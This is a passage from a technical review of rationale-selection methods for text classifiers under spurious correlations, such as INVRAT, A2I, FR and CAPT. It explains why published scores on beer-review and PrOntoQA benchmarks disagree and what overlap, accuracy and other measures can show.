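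All text experiments used a single random seed, so the size of the gains is uncertain. In the later comparison with N2R, A2I improved on RNP by less than two points on every dataset. The beer reviews came from the decorrelated subset, and Liu and colleagues didn't test on text with changed correlations. They argue that A2I should also help against ordinary spurious features, because the attacker can select a complaint about taste from a review with a positive appearance rating, which trains the predictor to ignore it. Such reviews are rarer in the original, correlated data, where A2I's help would matter most.

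### Larger language models

The added-text studies date from 2022 and use BERT and RoBERTa, which are far smaller than current language models. In 2025, Liu and colleagues included a comparison with a larger model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. After fine-tuning on labels, Llama had an F1 of 60.2 for appearance, 59.8 for aroma and 50.4 for palate. RNP with A2I, selecting 10% of the words, scored 57.8, 66.6 and 62.0. With two examples in the prompt and no fine-tuning, Llama scored 21 or less on all three aspects.

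This comparison measures the quality of the rationales but not robustness. Llama often failed to state a label clearly, so it has no accuracy figures. The expected answer also put the label before the rationale, so the rationale could not have been the basis for the label. A language model would have a selection bottleneck only if it first extracted the relevant text and then, in a separate run, answered from the extract alone.

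Gui and Ji (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in LLMs via Causality-Aware Post-Training*, make a similar point about chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning before answering. The reasoning could screen out spurious associations only if the answer depended on it alone, but in practice the model still has access to the original prompt when it answers.

Their own method, CAPT, hides information from the model by replacing words rather than selecting a short part of the text, so it isn't rationalization. But it does test a two-step model under a change in the data. GPT-4o-mini finds the events in a question and replaces them with placeholders. CAPT then assigns a random capital letter to each placeholder, and a smaller model, Qwen2.5-3B, learns to answer from the rewritten question. An advantage over a learned mask is that the choice of letter can't encode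 the answer, because chance decides which letter stands for which event (own reasoning).

The clearest results come from PrOntoQA, a set of true-or-false logic questions. One test set uses familiar facts, another swaps the events so that the statements contradict common sense, and a third uses meaningless names. The table gives accuracy in percent. The Qwen models were fine-tuned on familiar questions to give only the answer:

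| Model | Familiar | Against common sense | Meaningless names |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.0 | 67.0 | 78.3 |
| GPT-4o, chain of thought | 86.5 | 80.3 | 80.5 |
| Qwen, 100 examples | 99.8 | 61.5 | 71.3 |
| Qwen with CAPT, 100 examples | 89.0 | 83.8 | 88.8 |
| Qwen, 90% of the data | 100.0 | 58.0 | 77.3 |
| Qwen with CAPT, 90% of the data | 99.3 | 91.5 | 95.5 |

Models fine-tuned in the ordinary way scored nearly perfectly on familiar questions but poorly when the events changed, and more data of the same kind didn't fix this. With CAPT, accuracy on the questions that contradict common sense rose by 22 points with 100 examples and by 33 with most of the data. The models are from 2024, so newer ones may show smaller drops.

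CAPT made less difference on CLadder, a set of questions about cause and effect. When Qwen was trained on written reasoning as well as answers, CAPT raised accuracy by seven to nine points with 100 examples. With 90% of the data, it lowered accuracy slightly on two of the three test sets and raised it by half a point on the third. Gui and Ji found that language models relied less on familiar associations in CLadder to begin with, which left less for CAPT to remove.

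The method also depends on knowing what to hide. Gui and Ji cite Lin and colleagues' proof that spurious and causal features can't be told apart without outside information, and they supply that information by assuming that the names of events don't affect the logic. The rules of the puzzle guarantee this in PrOntoQA. Beer reviews have no similar rule for which words can be replaced, since "lemon" may describe the smell in one sentence and the taste in the next.

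## Why published scores disagree and what they measure

Most of the text experiments so far compare methods by their F1 against human annotations. But the same method can have quite different F1 scores in different papers. INVRAT's scores for beer appearance, with rationales of about a tenth of the review, are an example. All figures are percentages:

| Paper | Rationale length | Encoder | Precision | Recall | F1 |
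|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chang and colleagues | 10 words in a single run | GRU | 49.5 | 20.9 | 29.4 |
| Liu and colleagues, 2023 | About 10% of the words | Not BERT | 42.6 | 31.5 | 36.2 |
| Zhang and colleagues | 10% of the words | BERT | 45.8 | 20.6 | 26.7 |
| Zhang and colleagues, with continuity penalty | 10% of the words | BERT | 56.4 | 27.3 | 36.7 |

Liu and colleagues didn't run INVRAT themselves. They copied its scores from the Inter_RAT paper by Yue and colleagues.

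### One method in three papers

Part of the disagreement comes from the unit of length. If a model selects s words with precision P, and the annotators marked a words, then

F1 = 2Ps / (s + a)

Selecting more words at the same precision raises F1 as long as the rationale is shorter than the annotated passage. The precision and recall that Chang and colleagues report imply an annotated passage of about 24 words, so their ten-word rationale has an F1 of 29.4. The annotated appearance reviews average 126 words, so a 10% rationale would have about 12.6 words and, at the same precision, an F1 of 34.4 (own arithmetic). Switching from ten words to 10% of the review could therefore account for about five of the seven points between the first two rows, without any improvement in what the model selects.

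The copied result also seems to come from rationales longer than 10%. Recall divided by precision equals the share of text selected divided by the share annotated. Since 18.5% of the text is annotated, INVRAT must have selected about 13.7%, or 17 words (own arithmetic). The same calculation for FR and MCD gives almost exactly the lengths that Liu and colleagues measured. A different way of averaging over reviews could also explain the mismatch for INVRAT. But the row with an F1 of 36.2 has the lowest precision of the four, and ten words at that precision would have an F1 of only 25.3.

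The continuity penalty matters even more. It raised INVRAT's F1 by ten points in Zhang and colleagues' experiments, which is more than the gap between the other two papers. It also changed the ranking. Without it, INVRAT tied with VIB, which has no invariance penalty and scored 26.8. Adding it put INVRAT ahead of VIB on appearance, 36.7 to 32.9, but INVRAT trailed by 4.5 points on aroma and 3.3 on palate. Chang and colleagues forced every model to select a single run of words after finding that the baselines did much worse with soft penalties.

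The training data also differ. INVRAT's original experiment used 10,000 reviews from the half of the data in which the aspects are most strongly correlated. Zhang and colleagues used 15,932 reviews of at most 120 words, from a public collection that Liu and colleagues describe as decorrelated. If other aspects predict the label poorly, an invariance penalty has little to correct, which could explain the tie with VIB.

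The environments were also harder to build. In the public collection, each review has a rating for only one aspect, so the regression that INVRAT's environments depend on is impossible. Zhang and colleagues trained a model for each aspect to predict its rating from the text, filled in the missing ratings with the predictions, and then followed the original procedure. A model trained to predict palate ratings may also rely on remarks about taste or smell. If so, the environments partly reflect the models' mistakes, and the correlations INVRAT needs to compare may hardly differ between environments. For the hotel reviews, Zhang and colleagues left INVRAT out because they couldn't build environments this way.

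No experiment changes only one of these factors, so we can't say exactly how much each contributes to the gaps. Length explains much of the first gap, and continuity could explain all of the second. The effects of BERT, the data and the environments have not been separated.

Comparing methods within a paper is safer, but the gap between them still varies from one set of results to another. On appearance, INVRAT leads RNP by 21.4 points in the original paper, 12.6 in the copied scores and 6.7 with BERT. On aroma, INVRAT leads by 8.4 points in the original paper with rationales of 20 words, but trails by 6.0 in the copied scores with rationales of 20% of the text.

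### When overlap with annotations indicates causality

Liu and colleagues argued in 2023 that annotation overlap is a robust measure of causality because annotators assign the label by looking at the causal text. This is reasonable if the same person marks the words that matter and decides the label from them. A model that selects the same words has then found what determined the label, at least if the annotator marked everything that mattered.

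On BeerAdvocate, the reviewers gave the ratings, while the annotators only marked the topic of each sentence, which may not be what determined the rating. In "the smell is stale", a selector that picks "the smell is" has perfect precision but leaves out the only word that shows whether the rating is good or bad.

Position can also produce overlap. Zhang and colleagues note that the first sentence of a review is usually about appearance, so they left that aspect out of their planted-punctuation test. A selector that always took the opening words might therefore score well on appearance without using the meaning of the text. None of the three papers includes such a baseline in its tables.

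A random baseline would also help. About 18.5% of the text is annotated for appearance, so words chosen at random would have about that precision. RNP's precision in INVRAT's original experiment was lower, at 13.5%, so RNP must have been selecting other parts of the review fairly consistently.

The annotated reviews are also very unbalanced, with only 13 negative reviews among the 936 for appearance. A selector that failed on all 13 would lose at most about 1.4% of its overlap score (own arithmetic). This is a serious weakness in the score if the selector treats positive and negative reviews differently, as it does when its selections encode the label.

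### Why accuracy can stay level

INVRAT's own results show how little accuracy depends on where the selected words come from:

| Setting | Model | F1 against annotations | Validation accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Appearance, 10 words | RNP | 8.1 | 75.20 |
| Appearance, 10 words | INVRAT | 29.4 | 75.65 |
| Appearance, 30 words | RNP | 29.3 | 81.65 |
| Appearance, 30 words | INVRAT | 60.7 | 82.85 |
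| Aroma, 30 words | Three-player | 39.7 | 84.40 |
| Aroma, 30 words | INVRAT | 53.8 | 84.40 |

With ten-word rationales, INVRAT's F1 is more than three times RNP's, but their accuracy differs by only nine of the 2,000 validation reviews. Lengthening the rationales from 10 to 30 words raises both models' accuracy by more than six points. In three of the nine combinations of aspect and length, the model with the highest F1 was also the most accurate, and in a fourth it tied for most accurate (own count). With three models, we would expect about three matches by chance.

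This result is expected when aspects are correlated. If a palate comment predicts the smell label as well as the smell comment does, selecting the smell comment instead corrects the explanation and leaves accuracy unchanged. The validation reviews probably still contain enough correlation for this to happen.

In 2025, Liu and colleagues concluded that prediction performance is a poor measure of a rationalization method, since a predictor can be accurate even when the selector picks trivial patterns. They therefore rely mainly on overlap, which is sensible for judging explanations but doesn't measure how accurate the predictor is on changed data.

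Some published accuracy figures are hard to interpret even as measures of prediction. The 2023 paper by Liu and colleagues lists 28,488 positive and 1,318 negative development reviews for appearance. A model that always answered "positive" would be right on 95.6% of these reviews and 98.6% of the annotated ones. The paper reports 81.5% accuracy for MCD, which is worse than always answering "positive" unless Liu and colleagues balanced the reviews before measuring accuracy. Another table in the paper gives 79.7% for what appears to be the same MCD result, with identical precision, recall and F1, so differences of a point or two in accuracy probably mean little.

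### Choosing which model to report

Researchers who train a model several times with different settings need a rule for choosing one version. Chang and colleagues chose the model with the highest accuracy on validation reviews in which the aspects were less correlated than in training. This choice let knowledge of how the data might change influence the results, even though the training algorithm didn't use that knowledge.

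Suppose one candidate model relies on the smell comment and is right 75% of the time everywhere. Another relies on the palate comment and is right 85% of the time in the training reviews, but only 60% of the time where the correlations are weak. Validation on reviews like those in training would select the palate model, but validation on reviews with weak correlations would select the smell model, whatever penalty either model had used.

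Two experiments with planted punctuation may show the effect. In the movie reviews, where the marks did not predict the label during validation, INVRAT never selected one. In the beer reviews used by Zhang and colleagues, the marks matched the label 80% of the time in both training and validation, and INVRAT selected them in 40.3% of the aroma validation reviews and 7.2% of the palate ones. The way the beer reviews were divided into environments may matter just as much. Because the 80% rate held throughout the data, dividing the reviews by their imputed ratings shouldn't change the marks' reliability, so the invariance penalty would have had almost no difference to detect.

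A fair comparison would give every method the same training reviews, encoder, type of mask and number of tuning attempts. It would set rationale length in the same unit for all of them, report the length each model selected, and average over several random seeds. It should fix the rule for choosing a model in advance and report results using two kinds of validation data, one like the training data and one with changed correlations. The final test should use a change in correlations that nobody used for tuning, and include a full-text classifier with and without the same penalty.

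The methods should also have access to the same outside information, including the ratings used to build environments. Lei and colleagues used nearly the same regression as the one behind INVRAT's environments, but to remove correlated reviews before training. In 2025, Liu and colleagues trained RNP on that decorrelated subset and reached 69.3% precision on appearance with 10% of the words selected, compared with 49.5% for INVRAT's ten words. Their RNP had more than three times as many training reviews and didn't require selecting a single run, so we can't tell from these results which approach is better. But anyone with the ratings needed for INVRAT's environments could instead filter the data and train plain RNP, and INVRAT's original experiments don't include this baseline.

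### Encoders and learning rates

Changing the encoder can matter more than changing the method. Liu and colleagues compared F1 on the decorrelated appearance reviews, with rationales about as long as the annotated passages. ELECTRA-small is a pretrained model smaller than BERT:

| Encoder | RNP | FR | MCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRU | 72.3 | 82.8 | 80.1 |
| ELECTRA-small | 13.7 | 14.6 | 85.2 |
| BERT | 14.7 | 29.8 | 87.1 |

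FR scores slightly higher than MCD with a GRU but 57 points lower with BERT. Random selection at this length would have an F1 of about 18.5, so RNP does worse than random with both pretrained encoders. The RNP and FR scores come from the FR paper, while Liu and colleagues produced the MCD scores themselves, so the methods may not have been tuned equally. When Liu and colleagues ran FR with ELECTRA-small, its precision for appearance was 19.1%, about the same as random selection, but its accuracy was 86.5%.

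Liu and colleagues suggest that pretrained models overfit more easily and that spurious correlations make this worse. Correlations created by the selector could be another cause, because a more powerful selector can encode the label more easily. MCD's training on full reviews may make such encoding less useful. But Liu and colleagues describe the obstacles as still mysterious and their own results with pretrained models as very sensitive to tuning. They ask researchers to test their claims on small models until someone understands the problem.

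The learning rate had a similar effect on FR. Zhang and colleagues first gave FR a higher learning rate than their own method, because its accuracy fell at the lower one. They later found that a lower rate, or half as many training epochs, made its rationales much better. These are their results on the beer reviews with planted punctuation, with accuracy measured on test reviews without the marks:

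| Model and learning rate | Aroma, F1 | Aroma, accuracy | Palate, F1 | Palate, accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FR, 0.00005 | 27.0 | 84.5 | 21.7 | 76.2 |
| FR, 0.00001 | 42.7 | 65.3 | 34.7 | 71.7 |
| FR, 0.000005 | 40.2 | 73.2 | 29.3 | 71.8 |
| FR, 0.00005, half the epochs | 39.0 | 78.0 | 32.6 | 76.3 |
| Causal rationalization | 37.8 | 85.0 | 23.8 | 73.0 |

FR has a lower F1 than causal rationalization on both aspects with the original settings, but a higher F1 on both with any of the other three. A setting unrelated to causality can therefore change which method appears to find better rationales.

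For aroma, the setting with the highest overlap has the lowest accuracy. The test reviews lack the planted marks, so better overlap went with worse performance on changed data. Choosing by accuracy would have selected the FR model with the worst aroma rationales. On the ordinary beer reviews, the best of the FR settings raised F1 to 26.3 for appearance, 35.4 for aroma and 31.8 for palate. Liu and colleagues later got similar scores for FR with BERT (26.4, 34.8 and 30.9), which suggests that the original settings were unusually poor for FR.

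### Comparisons with language models

Rationale length also affects Liu and colleagues' comparison with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. When RNP with A2I selected about 10% of the words, the fine-tuned Llama had a higher F1 for appearance and a lower one for aroma. With about 20% selected, both results reverse. RNP with A2I then scores 76.2 to Llama's 60.2 on appearance and 54.5 to Llama's 59.8 on aroma. It is ahead at both lengths only on palate. Even a perfect 10% rationale can't score above about 70 for appearance (own arithmetic), so a comparison at that length puts the selector at a disadvantage if the language model can choose longer passages.

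Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is a small model from 2024, so these results are weak evidence about the best current language models. The earlier test used an even older system, ChatGPT, whose extracts from criminal cases annotators rated slightly below Inter_RAT's. A useful test with a stronger model would fix the length of the extract, have the model answer from the extract alone in a separate run, and measure accuracy after the correlations change.

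### What each measure can show

| Measure | What it can show | What it can't show |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on data like the training data | How well the predictor can recover the label from the rationale | Whether it relies on the causal text, a spurious feature or a code |
| Accuracy after a known change | How well the model handles that change | How it would handle a different change |
| Annotation overlap | Whether the selected words lie in the passages people marked | Whether those words determined the label, or whether predictions are robust |
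| Share of planted marks selected | Whether the selector avoids a known feature that is easy to remove | Whether it avoids spurious features that occur naturally |
| People's guesses about the aspect | Whether readers can recognize the topic of a rationale | Whether the rationale supports the predicted rating |
| Necessity and sufficiency score | How much the predictor depends on each selected word | Whether the word caused the real label |
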